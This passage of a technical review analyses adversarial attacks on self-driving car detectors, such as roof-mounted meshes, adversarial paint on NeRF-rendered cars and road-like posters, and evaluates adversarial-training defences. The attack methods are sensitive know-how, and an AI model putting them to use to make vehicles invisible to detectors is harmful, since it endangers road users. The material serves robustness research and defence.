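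Differences in car size are another part of the problem. Lehner and colleagues tried an existing method that rescales the KITTI cars to the average dimensions in the test dataset and then fine-tunes the detector. Rescaling alone raised PointPillars to 49.27 on Waymo and 48.23 on rare damaged cars, well above the results for deformation alone. The two methods together reached 51.32 and 76.42. A box of the wrong size can fail the 0.7 limit even if its heading is right, which may be why deformation helped so much more once the sizes were correct. But rescaling requires knowing the average car size in advance, and an unusual car may be far from it.

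### Which deformations help

Stronger attacks did not produce better training data. Lehner and colleagues compared their fields with four attacks computed separately for each car. The strongest made PointPillars fail on 99.8 per cent of the altered cars, but training on its examples left AP on Waymo at 40.54, slightly below the original detector's. Its altered cars no longer looked like cars. Raising the limit on the fields from 30 to 60 cm also increased the success rate, to 87.1 per cent, but the detector trained on these deformations lost 1.7 per cent of its AP on KITTI.

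Several different alterations helped almost as much on rare damaged cars as the full method, which reached 30.37. Fields without the ray and smoothness rules gave 27.55, and deleting the 10 per cent of points that mattered most to the detector gave 28.10. In the 2023 paper, Lehner and colleagues also trained PointPillars with fields learned against a network for a different task, and obtained 28.15. None of these alternatives raised AP on Waymo by more than 0.1 points. The benefit for rare cars seems to come from varied training examples in general, while the full method's gain on Waymo depended on its particular combination of learning and rules. That gain also depended on the number of viewing groups, since using one group or 360 gave no improvement over the original detector on Waymo. If the Waymo scores guided the choice of 12 groups, the reported gain is somewhat too high.

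With roof loads, random shapes worked nearly as well as adversarial ones. The closest comparison here uses random fields that follow all the rules but are not learned. Training with them gave 21.75 on rare damaged cars, slightly less than ordinary training. However, the unlearned vectors start at about 1 cm and partly cancel when the program averages them, so this probably tested very small dents. A fairer comparison would use smooth random dents as deep as the learned ones.

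The 2023 paper extends the method to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. Each vector has a fourth component that changes a point's reflectance by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Lehner and colleagues set all reflectance values to zero, the original network's score for cars (the IoU between predicted and true points) fell from 96.0 to 23.2, while the hardened network's fell only to 83.1. This is some evidence that training can reduce dependence on a signal that paint can alter, although the score for bicycles on unaltered scans dropped from 47.2 to 33.4. The experiment did not include a detector that predicts boxes.

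### Why this is not yet protection against an attacker

Results on simulated cars in CrashD and real cars in Waymo support the claim that a hardened detector copes better with unusual cars. But nobody designed those cars to exploit the detector, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how it would handle the worst shape an attacker could find.

Lehner and colleagues state that they measured all attack success rates on the baseline detector, so these rates do not fill this gap. The 63.4 per cent describes how well the fields work before hardening. An adaptive test would involve learning new fields against the hardened PointPillars, as Tu and colleagues did with roof loads.

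The fields also differ from anything an attacker could build, because a real car has to keep one shape. As a car drives past the scanner, it moves from one viewing group to the next, and the program would give it a different shape in each. The version with a single field for all angles is closer to a real car, and its success rate of 55.1 per cent suggests that one fixed shape might also work. But its deformation still depends on where the scanner stands, because it is projected onto the scanner's line of sight.

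### Training on moved, deleted and added points

Zhang and colleagues train against an optimising adversary, but it edits the scan itself. Of their three attacks, one shifts every point by a small distance, another deletes the 2 per cent of points with the most influence on the loss, and the third adds 164 points near influential places. They train eight detectors against each attack separately and report mAP for cars, pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI.

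This is adversarial training in the proper sense, because the program computes new changes for each scan as the detector learns. But the search is very short. For the shifting attack, training takes one step with a limit of 5 cm per point, while the final test takes 40 steps with a limit of 10 cm. In the test, each step is at most a thirtieth of the limit. If training used the same rule, its single step moved a point less than 2 mm from its starting position, so the training noise was nearly random.

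To preserve accuracy on clean scans, Zhang and colleagues propose balanced adversarial focal training, which computes one loss on the clean scan, $L_c$, and another on the attacked scan, $L_a$, and gives more weight to the larger. For the clean scan, the calculation is

$$p_c=\frac{e^{-L_c}}{e^{-L_c}+e^{-L_a}},\qquad \tilde w_c=-(1-p_c)^2\log p_c+0.5$$

The attacked scan gets a weight $\tilde w_a$ in the same way, and the program divides both weights by their sum. If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, then $p_c$ is 0.73, and the final weights are 0.30 for the clean scan and 0.70 for the attacked one. If the detector later does worse on clean scans, the clean weight rises again.

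The following table shows mAP for the shifting attack, with the conventional method under "adversarial" and the new one under "balanced".

| Detector | Clean: ordinary | Clean: adversarial | Clean: balanced | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 59.67 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
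| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 56.22 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 35.37 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 13.63 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

Conventional adversarial training lowered clean mAP by 1.9 points on average. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for PDV, a voxel detector that also uses point density. Balanced training raised clean mAP by 0.3 points on average, though PointPillars still lost 2.1. Six of the eight detectors, however, did worse under attack with balanced training than with conventional training. Some of the benefit comes from training on clean and attacked scans together. When Zhang and colleagues added the two losses without weights, PDV scored 73.59 on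 clean scans and 72.48 under attack. Weighting the losses raised those scores by 0.75 and 4.13 points.

### Signs of a weak attack

After conventional adversarial training, SECOND, PDV and Part-A² all score higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. SECOND's mAP, for example, rises from 65.62 to 84.99. An adversary can always leave every point in place, so an attack should never raise the score this much. The search evidently failed to find harmful noise.

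A likely cause is the step that sorts points into voxels. The attack computes its gradients for one arrangement of voxels, but the shifted points can land in different voxels. Even on the undefended SECOND, noise in the usual direction sometimes raised mAP slightly, and Zhang and colleagues made the attack work by reversing the sign of the noise. This reversal may not suit the hardened detector. Another possible cause is that the attack uses the true boxes to compute the noise, so the noise can contain information about those boxes that a detector trained on it may learn to use.

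Testing the hardened SECOND against noise made for other networks would be a useful check. The undefended SECOND kept 70.8 per cent of its clean mAP under noise optimised on SECOND itself. It kept only 49.8 per cent under noise made for PointRCNN, which works on raw points, and 48.1 per cent under noise made for a segmentation network. These transfer tests covered only undefended detectors, so the hardened SECOND's score of 84.99 is poor evidence of robustness until someone repeats them on it.

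The results for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable, because their scores under attack remain well below their clean scores. Hardening raised all three substantially, but 3DSSD and PointRCNN still lost about half of their mAP under attack. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues recomputed the noise against the hardened detectors or reused the noise made for the originals. If they reused it, even these improvements would shrink under an adaptive attack.

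PointPillars could gain almost as much from a change in its design. Its network receives each point's distance from the centre of its column and from the average position of the points in that column. Removing these two inputs, without adversarial training, raised the share of clean mAP it kept under the shifting attack from 7 to 64 per cent.

### Other attacks, other detectors and bad weather

The gains were much smaller when the attacker deleted points. Across the eight detectors, average mAP under this attack rose from 45.0 to 51.2 with conventional adversarial training and to 51.3 with the balanced method. Ordinary detectors average 72.1 on clean scans. 3DSSD did not improve. This fits the suspicion that mist would be harder to train against than roof loads.

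A training method that works for one detector can harm another. Training against added points seriously harmed the two detectors that work on raw points. The conventional method cut PointRCNN's clean mAP from 72.62 to 36.93 and its mAP under attack from 56.80 to 30.35. Balanced training avoided most of this loss, but PointRCNN still did slightly worse under attack than it did with no defence.

Zhang and colleagues tested each hardened detector only against the type of attack it had trained on, so their comparison does not show whether training on shifted points helps against deleted ones. Results from undefended detectors give reason to doubt that it does. PointRCNN was the hardest detector for Tu and colleagues to fool with roof loads, yet shifting its input points by up to 10 cm cuts its mAP by 86 per cent. Its resistance to roof loads does not extend to point noise, and the protection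 gained by training on point noise may be just as specific.

There is better evidence of protection against disturbances that no attacker designed. Zhang and colleagues tested the balanced detectors on five simulated disturbances that were not part of the training: missing laser beams, snow, partly missing objects, random jitter and interference from other scanners. They report that these detectors consistently did better than ordinary ones. Training SECOND against deleted points raised its mAP by 3.12 points when half of the 64 beams were missing, by 3.58 when each object had lost half its points, and by 0.88 in simulated snow.

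## Detectors that combine camera and LiDAR

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, tested whether a detector that uses both a camera and LiDAR is harder to fool than one that uses LiDAR alone. They gave an object on a car's roof a texture as well as a shape, so that it could mislead both sensors. The camera was easier to corrupt than the LiDAR. Adversarial training prevented most of the missed cars but removed only about a third of the false detections, in which the detector reports a car where there is none.

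### One mesh in two sensors

The mesh has 162 vertices and 320 triangles, as in the LiDAR-only roof experiment, but each triangle also carries a 5 × 5 grid of colours. The optimiser can therefore adjust 24,000 colour values as well as 486 coordinates. The mesh must fit in a box 1.6 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1 m high.

The program places the mesh at the centre of the car's roof, aligned with the car's heading, and computes both sensors' data from that single 3D placement so that they are consistent. Ray casting produces the LiDAR points. For the image, a renderer uses the position and lens parameters of the camera that took the original picture and lights the mesh from one direction to imitate sunlight.

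The mesh also has to block whatever is behind it and be hidden by whatever is in front of it. In the LiDAR scan, the program compares the depths of each original point and the corresponding simulated point and discards the farther one, whereas the LiDAR-only experiment kept both. A photograph contains no depth, so a separate network uses the image and the LiDAR points to estimate the depth at every pixel, and the program uses these estimates to remove the hidden parts of the mesh. The simulation leaves out shadows, transparency and reflective materials.

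Both renderers pass gradients back to the mesh, so the attack doesn't need a genetic algorithm. The optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{miss}}+\sum_{b\in B_0}\log(1-s_b)+0.001\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$$

The terms for missed cars and for smoothness are the same as in the LiDAR-only attack. The middle term rewards false detections. $B_0$ is the set of proposed boxes that overlap no real object, and $s_b$ is the confidence of box $b$. Raising a false box's confidence from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers its contribution from −0.22 to −2.30. As before, the goal is to find one mesh that works on any car.

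### Which sensor is easier to corrupt

Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a detector with one branch for the front camera's image and another for the LiDAR points. The image branch produces features on a flat grid of pixels, which the detector must place in 3D before combining them with the LiDAR features. To do this, it matches each LiDAR point to a pixel and assigns the image feature at that pixel to the point's position in space.

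To compare the sensors, Tu and colleagues optimised some meshes with gradients from only one of the two branches. They still rendered these meshes into the data from both sensors, because a real object would appear in both. They tested on KITTI and on Xenith, a larger dataset that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

The table shows the percentage of cars detected before the attack that the detector then missed, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, and the percentage of attacks that produced at least one false detection. A detection counts as false if its IoU with every real object is below 0.3 and it does not overlap any box the detector produced before the attack.

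| Detector | Mesh optimised against | KITTI: missed | KITTI: false | Xenith: missed | Xenith: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.85 | 4.84 | 23.80 | 10.70 |
| Camera and LiDAR | nothing (random mesh) | 5.68 | 2.01 | 5.06 | 4.15 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR branch | 7.99 | 2.36 | 9.52 | 6.21 |
| Camera and LiDAR | image branch | 26.06 | 3.40 | 42.81 | 10.78 |
| Camera and LiDAR | both branches | 32.76 | 4.38 | 43.15 | 11.77 |

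A mesh optimised against the LiDAR branch of the combined detector hid only slightly more cars than a random mesh. The camera therefore protects against attacks that rely on shape, which hid between a quarter and a third of the cars from the LiDAR-only detector. But it also lets attackers use texture. On Xenith, the combined detector missed 43 per cent of the cars, compared with 24 per cent for the LiDAR-only one. On KITTI the two were almost equal, so the evidence that adding a camera makes a detector more vulnerable overall comes from only one dataset.

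The comparison between the branches is not perfectly even, because colour has no effect on the simulated LiDAR points. The attack on the LiDAR branch could therefore use only the mesh's shape, while the attack on the image branch could use both shape and colour. Any change of shape made to mislead the camera also altered the LiDAR points, so the results show which branch an attacker can exploit more, but they don't isolate the effect of corrupted images.

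The mesh was also less effective on a dataset it was not optimised on. The KITTI mesh hid 14.2 per cent of the cars on Xenith, and the Xenith mesh hid 12.6 per cent on KITTI. Both figures are more than twice the rate for a random mesh, but less than half the rate for a mesh optimised on the dataset it was tested on.

### Training against the mesh

To save computation, Tu and colleagues keep one mesh throughout training. In each round, they update it five times to make it more harmful to the detector, then update the detector once on the altered scenes, using the true boxes as labels. The mesh gets more updates per detector update than in the LiDAR-only experiment, but without that experiment's regular restarts, training may cover a smaller variety of objects.

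A second version of the defence adds feature denoising to the image branch. After every residual block, one of the repeated units that make up the image network, Tu and colleagues insert a layer that computes a non-local mean. In its basic form, this is

$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j}{\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)}$$

where $x_i$ is the feature at position $i$ of the image, $j$ runs over the other positions as well as $i$ itself, and the weight $w$ is larger for features that resemble each other. Suppose a feature has the value 10 and gives itself half the weight, and the other half goes equally to two similar features with values of 6 and 4. The average is 7.5. An unusually strong response, such as one caused by an adversarial texture, thus moves towards the values of similar features elsewhere in the image. The network trains with these layers in place, so it can learn to use the smoothed features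 without losing too much detail.

Tu and colleagues also tried JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image before the detector processes it. They report the results of all three defences on Xenith, in per cent:

| Defence | Missed cars | False detections | Either failure | AP on unaltered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 | 84.64 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19 | 9.45 | 49.60 | 84.52 |
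| Adversarial training | 7.83 | 8.29 | 14.97 | 84.16 |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.57 | 7.53 | 10.82 | 83.97 |

Adversarial training alone prevented 82 per cent of the misses, and adding denoising raised this to 92 per cent. AP on unaltered scenes fell by 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively. JPEG compression did not reduce the number of missed cars. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because a texture optimised over many poses doesn't depend on the fine detail that compression removes.

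Adversarial training reduced false detections by only 30 per cent, or 36 per cent when combined with denoising. After hardening, false detections were the more common failure.

Some of these false detections may have little to do with the optimisation, since a random mesh caused them in 4.15 per cent of cases on the undefended detector. If that rate was the same on the hardened detector, hardening cut the excess over a random mesh by more than half, from 7.6 to 3.4 percentage points. This is only a rough estimate, because Tu and colleagues did not report the random-mesh rate after hardening.

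Tu and colleagues do not make clear in the main text whether they optimised a new mesh against each hardened detector. If they reused the mesh made for the original detector, the attack was not adaptive, and a new search might hide more cars. The added benefit of denoising is also uncertain, because each row describes a single trained detector and they did not test denoising without adversarial training.

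### Why false detections may persist

Tu and colleagues trace many of the false detections to the step that matches pixels with LiDAR points. Objects far apart in space can be neighbours in an image, so a small matching error can assign the mesh's image features to a LiDAR point far behind it.

Suppose a car in the next lane carries the mesh, whose outer edge is 10 m ahead of the camera and 3 m to the side. With a focal length of 700 pixels, the edge appears 700 × 3/10 = 210 pixels from the centre of the image. The LiDAR records a point on a wall 60 m away, just past that edge. If the self-driving car moves forward 20 cm before the camera takes its picture, the edge shifts to 700 × 3/9.8 = 214 pixels, while the wall hardly moves in the image. The mesh now covers the pixel that the detector matches with the wall point, so the detector attaches the mesh's features to the wall, 50 m behind the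 mesh, and may report a car there.

Delays between LiDAR and camera measurements are normal, because a LiDAR scans continuously as it rotates but a camera records the whole image at once. At 50 km/h, a car travels 20 cm in about 14 milliseconds. Even with perfect timing, an adversarial mesh can affect image features outside its own outline, because an image network computes each feature from a patch of surrounding pixels.

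This may explain why training helps so much more with missed cars. The LiDAR points of the car under the mesh are still in the right place, so the detector can learn to rely on them when the image is misleading. Training does not correct the matching errors. The detector could learn to ignore strong image features that the LiDAR data do not support. But distant cars return few LiDAR points, so it could then miss real cars that are far away.

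Tu and colleagues offer their explanation as a belief and support it with pictures of the mesh's features spreading along the camera's line of sight. They did not test it by correcting the matches and recounting the false detections, which would show how many errors come from the matching and how many from the network's remaining sensitivity to the texture.

### Newer fusion detectors

Later research also found that cameras are a weak point, though not for every detector. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors with patches that changed only the image. A patch on the target object lowered the average detection confidence for that object from 0.728 to 0.156. One of the six, DeepInteraction, gains little accuracy from its camera in ordinary use (a published mAP of 0.699, compared with 0.692 for its LiDAR-only version), but the patch still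 cut its confidence in the target from 0.658 to 0.110.

A patch on the road also hid the objects around it from two versions of another detector, BEVFusion, and mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353 on one and from 0.886 to 0.553 on the other. Road patches had almost no effect on the other four fusion detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when radar replaces LiDAR. Across five fusion designs, changes to the camera image did much more harm than the radar changes tested.

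In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an exception. They optimised the colours and shape of a traffic cone so that detectors would miss the cone itself, then replaced the normal cone with the adversarial one in the camera image, the LiDAR data or both. The table shows the detector's average confidence in the cone.

| Adversarial cone appears in | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
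| neither sensor | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

DeepInteraction was again much more sensitive to the image, but BEVFusion was more sensitive to the LiDAR data. This test separates the sensors more cleanly than blocking gradients, because it changes one sensor's data and leaves the other's normal. It still favours the LiDAR attack somewhat, because it replaced the current LiDAR scan and all the earlier scans that the detector uses, but only the front camera's data. Denoising only the image branch of BEVFusion would leave it vulnerable to the more damaging LiDAR attack.

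No one appears to have published a test of Tu and colleagues' defence on a current camera-LiDAR detector. Cui and colleagues kept their detectors' weights fixed, and recent hardening experiments, such as those in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, use camera-only detectors. The evidence for the defence, a large fall in missed cars and a smaller fall in false detections, therefore comes from one detector and one dataset.

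Repeating the experiment with BEVFusion would need a more elaborate renderer, because BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR scan with nine earlier ones, each taken from a different place as the car moved. When Cui and colleagues inserted a normal cone only into the current scan, BEVFusion's average confidence in it was 0.327, compared with 0.443 when they rendered it separately into every scan. If training examples included the added objects only in the current scan, the detector might learn to recognise them by their absence from the earlier ones.

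*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2022), which studies 2D detection, reports that adversarially training a fusion model on one sensor often reduced its robustness and could make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other sensor. Training on both sensors together reduced these problems but did not significantly improve robustness. Tu and colleagues may have achieved a much better result because their task was easier, since their detector had to withstand a single object that works across all scenes.

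Tu and colleagues expect adversarial training to be specific to the attack used in it, and recommend better ways of combining the sensors. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes training a model to detect when one sensor's features disagree with the rest and to rely less on that sensor. This could help with false detections, where the image appears to show a car but the LiDAR data do not. But the method assumes that the attacker has corrupted only one sensor, and a solid object on a vehicle's roof changes the data from both.

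## Pasting a rendered adversarial car into camera images

A camera-only detector has no LiDAR points to rely on when a texture misleads it. In Adv3D, Li and colleagues optimised a car's paint to make a camera detector miss other road users nearby. They then trained a detector on images with this car pasted in and tested the detector on the same car and a second one made the same way.

### A car stored as a neural network

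Optimising the paint requires pictures of the car from many angles and a way to trace gradients from each picture back to the paint. A neural radiance field (NeRF) provides both. It is a small neural network that stores an object as a function: for any point in space, it returns a colour and a density, which is near zero in air and high at a surface. To compute one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera, samples $K$ points along it and blends their colours:

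$$C=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}T_k\left(1-e^{-\tau_k\Delta}\right)c_k,\qquad T_k=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k'<k}\tau_{k'}\Delta\Big)$$

Here $c_k$ and $\tau_k$ are the colour and density at point $k$, $\Delta$ is the spacing between points, and $T_k$ is the share of light that gets past the earlier points. Suppose the ray crosses empty air and reaches a red door, where the first point blocks 90 per cent of the light. That point supplies 90 per cent of the pixel's colour, and an equally dense point just behind it adds 9 per cent. Every operation in the formula is smooth, so gradients can pass from the pixel to the colours $c_k$.

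NeRFs can also vary colour with viewing direction to reproduce reflections. Li and colleagues leave this out, so a point on their car has the same colour from every direction, like matt paint.

The car comes from *Lift3D* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by the same group that built a generator of ordinary cars to enlarge driving datasets. *Lift3D* used StyleGAN2, a network that generates photographs, to picture imaginary cars from 200 viewpoints. It then fitted one shared NeRF to these pictures, with a separate code (a list of numbers) for each car. Adv3D uses one code for shape, which sets the densities, and another for texture, which sets the colours. The attack changes only the texture code, so the car keeps the body of a normal vehicle and an attacker would need only paint or stickers to copy it.

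### How the paint affects the rest of the scene

At each step of the search, the program picks a random position and heading on the ground in front of the camera, renders the car there, pastes it into an image from the training set and runs the detector. It then adjusts the texture code $z$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mathcal{B},\,x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[-\log\big(1-P(I(x,b,z))\big)\big]$$

where $b$ is the pose, $x$ the original image, $I$ the image with the car pasted in, and $P$ the confidence of the boxes that the detector proposes. The formula contains no true boxes, so the attacker needs access to the detector but no labelled data. It also penalises every box in the scene. A roof load has to sit on the car it hides, whereas this car can hide others without touching them, and often hides itself as well.

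Li and colleagues tested the texture on nuScenes validation scenes not used in the search. It lowered the mAP of BEVDet, a BEV camera detector, from 0.307 to 0.132. They paste one car into each image, and nuScenes has six cameras. A car in a single view could hardly halve a score computed over all six, so the test probably put an adversarial car in every view. One such car on a real road would reduce detection accuracy less.

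Part of the fall comes from pasting in a car at all, whatever its texture. When Li and colleagues pasted in the same car with its ordinary paint, mAP fell by 0.073, to 0.234. The adversarial texture accounts for the remaining 0.102 of the 0.175 lost to the adversarial car.

According to Li and colleagues, an ordinary pasted car lowers the score because it covers other objects and because the validation labels omit it, so a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm. The missing label is unlikely to explain the whole loss. The nuScenes mAP averages ten classes, so false boxes in the car class alone would have to cut the AP for cars by 0.73 to lower the mAP by 0.073. Most of the loss probably comes from covered objects, or from false boxes in several classes at once.

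Li and colleagues divided the ground between 10 and 15 m ahead, and up to 5 m to either side, into a grid of 100 cells. They tested the adversarial car in each cell and at 30 headings. mAP fell by more than 30 per cent in every case, which they take as proof that the attack works in all poses. But the ordinary car lowered mAP by 24 per cent on average, so the texture may add little in the poses where the attack was weakest. The attack was strongest when the car was close to the camera or broadside to it, because more of the texture was visible.

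The attack works almost as well when the adversarial texture covers only part of the car. mAP fell to between 0.148 and 0.151 with the texture on only the front, the side or the rear, and to 0.132 with it on the full body.

### The stored-image defence

Li and colleagues judged that full adversarial training requires too much computation, and rendering with a NeRF adds more. If the car fills 200 × 100 pixels of an image and the renderer samples 64 points per ray, rendering the car once requires 1.28 million evaluations of the network.

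Instead, they finish one adversarial texture before defensive training begins. They render the car with it in many poses and save the pictures. Each time the training program loads an image, it pastes in one of the saved pictures with a probability of 30 per cent. The detector then trains as usual, and the pasting adds almost no computation.

The pasted images in Adv3D look less natural than the training images in Lift3D. Li and colleagues kept the generated cars in Lift3D on the drivable part of the scene, drew a shadow under each one and blurred its outline. For Adv3D, they describe choosing positions uniformly at random on a patch of ground, and they acknowledge that the car's lighting does not match the scene. The pasting formula also ignores depth, so a car rendered 14 m away can cover a pedestrian 8 m away. Tu and colleagues avoided this error in their camera-LiDAR experiment by estimating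 the depth of every pixel.

### Whether the pasted car has a label

Lift3D gives every generated car a correct 3D box. Adv3D doesn't specify whether the pasted adversarial car has one during defence training, and how to interpret the result depends on this.

If the pasted car is labelled during training, the detector learns that the adversarial pattern belongs to a vehicle and that the surrounding objects are still there. The test then understates the benefit, because the validation labels omit the pasted car and detecting it counts as a false positive.

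If the adversarial car has no label, the detector learns during training to treat it as background. This could raise the test score, since the evaluation also treats the car as background, but it would be dangerous on the road. The detector might find the pedestrian beside the car more reliably but overlook the car itself.

Adding the pasted cars to the validation labels would distinguish these cases, because the experimenters could then report how often the hardened detector finds the adversarial car and how often it finds other objects.

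### What the hardened detector gained

The table gives the results on nuScenes validation images. "Ordinary" means a detector without the defence.

| Validation images | NDS: ordinary | NDS: hardened | mAP: ordinary | mAP: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.304 | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| With the car used in training | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| With a different adversarial car | – | 0.228 | – | 0.130 |

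The defence raised mAP by 0.049 against the car used in training. The hardened detector still scores 0.074 lower with this car in view than on clean images, but BEVDet lost almost the same amount, 0.073, to a car in ordinary paint, so training may have removed most of the harm caused by the texture itself.

Against the different car, the hardened detector's mAP was 0.130, about half its clean score. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to training with a single fixed adversarial car. Their explanation is plausible and fits PIXOR's better result with varied roof loads, although the two experiments also differ in sensor, detector and type of attack. One could test it directly by hardening copies of one camera detector with 1, 10 and 100 textures and comparing them on textures not used in training.

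The failure also makes it less likely that the defended detector had learned to spot pasted cars by their wrong lighting or missing shadows instead of their texture. The second adversarial car presumably had the same flaws, so a detector that relied on them should have coped with it too.

### How firm the numbers are

Li and colleagues do not report how far the second car lowers an undefended detector's mAP, so the hardened detector's 0.130 could be a small gain (if the undefended score were 0.10) or a loss (if it were 0.16). The separate textures for the front, side and rear all had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the search produces textures of fairly similar strength. The second car would therefore probably have lowered an undefended BEVDet's mAP to about 0.132.

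It is also unclear which detector Li and colleagues used to optimise the second car. They write that they trained it "in the same way", which suggests they used the original detector. If so, they did not test an adaptive attack.

The undefended detector's clean score is also inconsistent with the transfer experiment. Its mAP is 0.248, while BEVDet's in that experiment is 0.307 and the lowest of any detector is 0.252. Its scores under attack, however, exactly match BEVDet's. One possible explanation is that Li and colleagues trained a weaker version of BEVDet for the defence experiment and took the attacked scores from the original.

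If so, the comparison should have included the weaker version under attack as a control. BEVDet lost 57 per cent of its mAP to the adversarial car. A detector that started at 0.248 and lost the same share would end at 0.107. The gain against the training car would then be 0.074 instead of 0.049, and the result against the second car would be about 0.02 better than no defence, assuming the two cars are equally harmful. Even so, the hardened detector loses about half its clean score to the second car.

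The rise in clean mAP from 0.248 to 0.255 is too small to interpret from one pair of scores. Even if it is real, the adversarial texture may not have caused it. Lift3D improved detectors by adding ordinary generated cars, and the 2024 survey *Neural Radiance Field in Autonomous Driving* describes similar gains from Drive-3DAug, another NeRF-based method. Training a third detector with the same car in ordinary paint would show how much the texture contributes.

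### Transfer of the attack

Li and colleagues also optimised a separate texture against each of five detectors and tested it on the other four. Textures made for the other detectors lowered BEVDet's mAP to between 0.140 and 0.148, nearly as far as the texture made for BEVDet itself, which lowered it to 0.132. DETR3D, which samples image features at only a few points, was the most robust. Its mAP fell from a clean score of 0.347 to between 0.170 and 0.212 under textures made for other detectors.

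All five detectors were undefended, so these results show how well the attack transfers but don't show whether the defence does. They suggest that a defender of BEVDet has to account for at least five separately optimised textures. The four optimised on the other detectors would have been a convenient test of the hardened model, especially since their effect on the undefended BEVDet is known.

### Training on varied road posters

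A collection of many patterns is a compromise between one stored texture and a new search at every step. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* tests such a collection, but with a different kind of attack. Its method, AdvRoad, produces posters that look like patches of road and make a camera detector detect a vehicle where there is none. Each poster measures 2 by 4 m and lies flat on the ground, 7 to 10 m from the self-driving car.

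To make the posters, the researchers cropped more than 2,000 pictures of road surface from drone photographs. They trained a generator network to turn a random vector into a poster that would resemble these pictures and make the detector predict a vehicle. For each new scene, a second search adjusts the vector over 30 steps to strengthen the effect, while keeping it close to its starting value. The researchers compared AdvRoad with AdvPoster, an earlier method that optimises the pixels of one conspicuous poster for all scenes.

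The defence was to add the posters to the training set and fine-tune the detectors for two more epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the percentage of 2,000 placements in which BEVDet reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The AdvRoad figure after fine-tuning is approximate.

| Poster | Original BEVDet | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – |
| Random pattern | 8.0 | – |
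| Photograph of a real vehicle | 30.4 | – |
| AdvRoad without the search for each scene | 23.4 | – |
| AdvRoad | 62.6 | about 20 |
| AdvPoster | 91.0 | below 2 |

After fine-tuning, the rate with the single AdvPoster fell to roughly what the researchers measured with no poster. This is a stronger version of the Adv3D result for the object used in training. Using a flat poster also avoids the labelling problem, because a detector should report nothing at its position.

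The researchers present the remaining 20 per cent as a sign of how well AdvRoad resists defences, but for a defender the result is more encouraging than the one from Adv3D. The search tailors each poster to its scene, so the test posters were almost certainly new to the detector, yet fine-tuning prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. Training on varied posters seems to have given some protection against unseen patterns from the same generator.

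That protection may be narrower than it looks. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* does not specify whether the search for each scene used the original or the fine-tuned detector, so the 20 per cent may not come from an adaptive attack. The researchers also report no clean accuracy after fine-tuning, and a detector that has learned to ignore anything resembling a patch of road could miss real objects. They do not report whether a detector fine-tuned only on AdvRoad posters would withstand AdvPoster, so it is unclear whether the protection extends beyond one generator.

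### Why a large collection can still miss the worst pattern

AdvRoad also shows that the worst patterns fool a detector much more often than typical ones. Posters drawn at random from the generator fooled the original BEVDet in 23.4 per cent of placements. The rate rose to 62.6 per cent after the 30-step search and 67.0 per cent after 50 steps.

An attacker can succeed without an adversarial generator. The researchers trained a second generator only to imitate road surfaces, then searched its output for posters that fooled BEVDet. The attack succeeded in 26.7 per cent of placements. Some images that look like ordinary road can therefore fool the detector, and a defender might not think to check them.

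A more aggressive generator would not necessarily produce a better set of training posters. When the researchers dropped the requirement that posters resemble road, the attack's success rate against BEVDet rose from 62.6 to 80.3 per cent, but the generator produced nearly the same poster from every random vector. Training on those posters would be something like training on the single texture of Adv3D. A useful collection needs a separate source of variety, such as the road pictures in AdvRoad or the regular restarts in the adversarial training against roof loads.

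Unoptimised photographs of real vehicles fooled BEVDet in 30.4 per cent of placements and BEVDet4D, a version that also uses earlier frames, in 45.1 per cent. AdvRoad fooled BEVDet4D in only 49.1 per cent. Driving datasets contain few life-size car pictures lying on the road, so part of the weakness is again probably a gap in the training data. Adding such pictures, labelled as empty road, would be an easy experiment.

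The researchers also trained a small network to find the poster in an image and mask it out before detection. With this defence, AdvRoad still fooled BEVDet in 32.4 per cent of placements, and AdvPoster did so in 19.7 per cent. Fine-tuning the detector worked better against both attacks.

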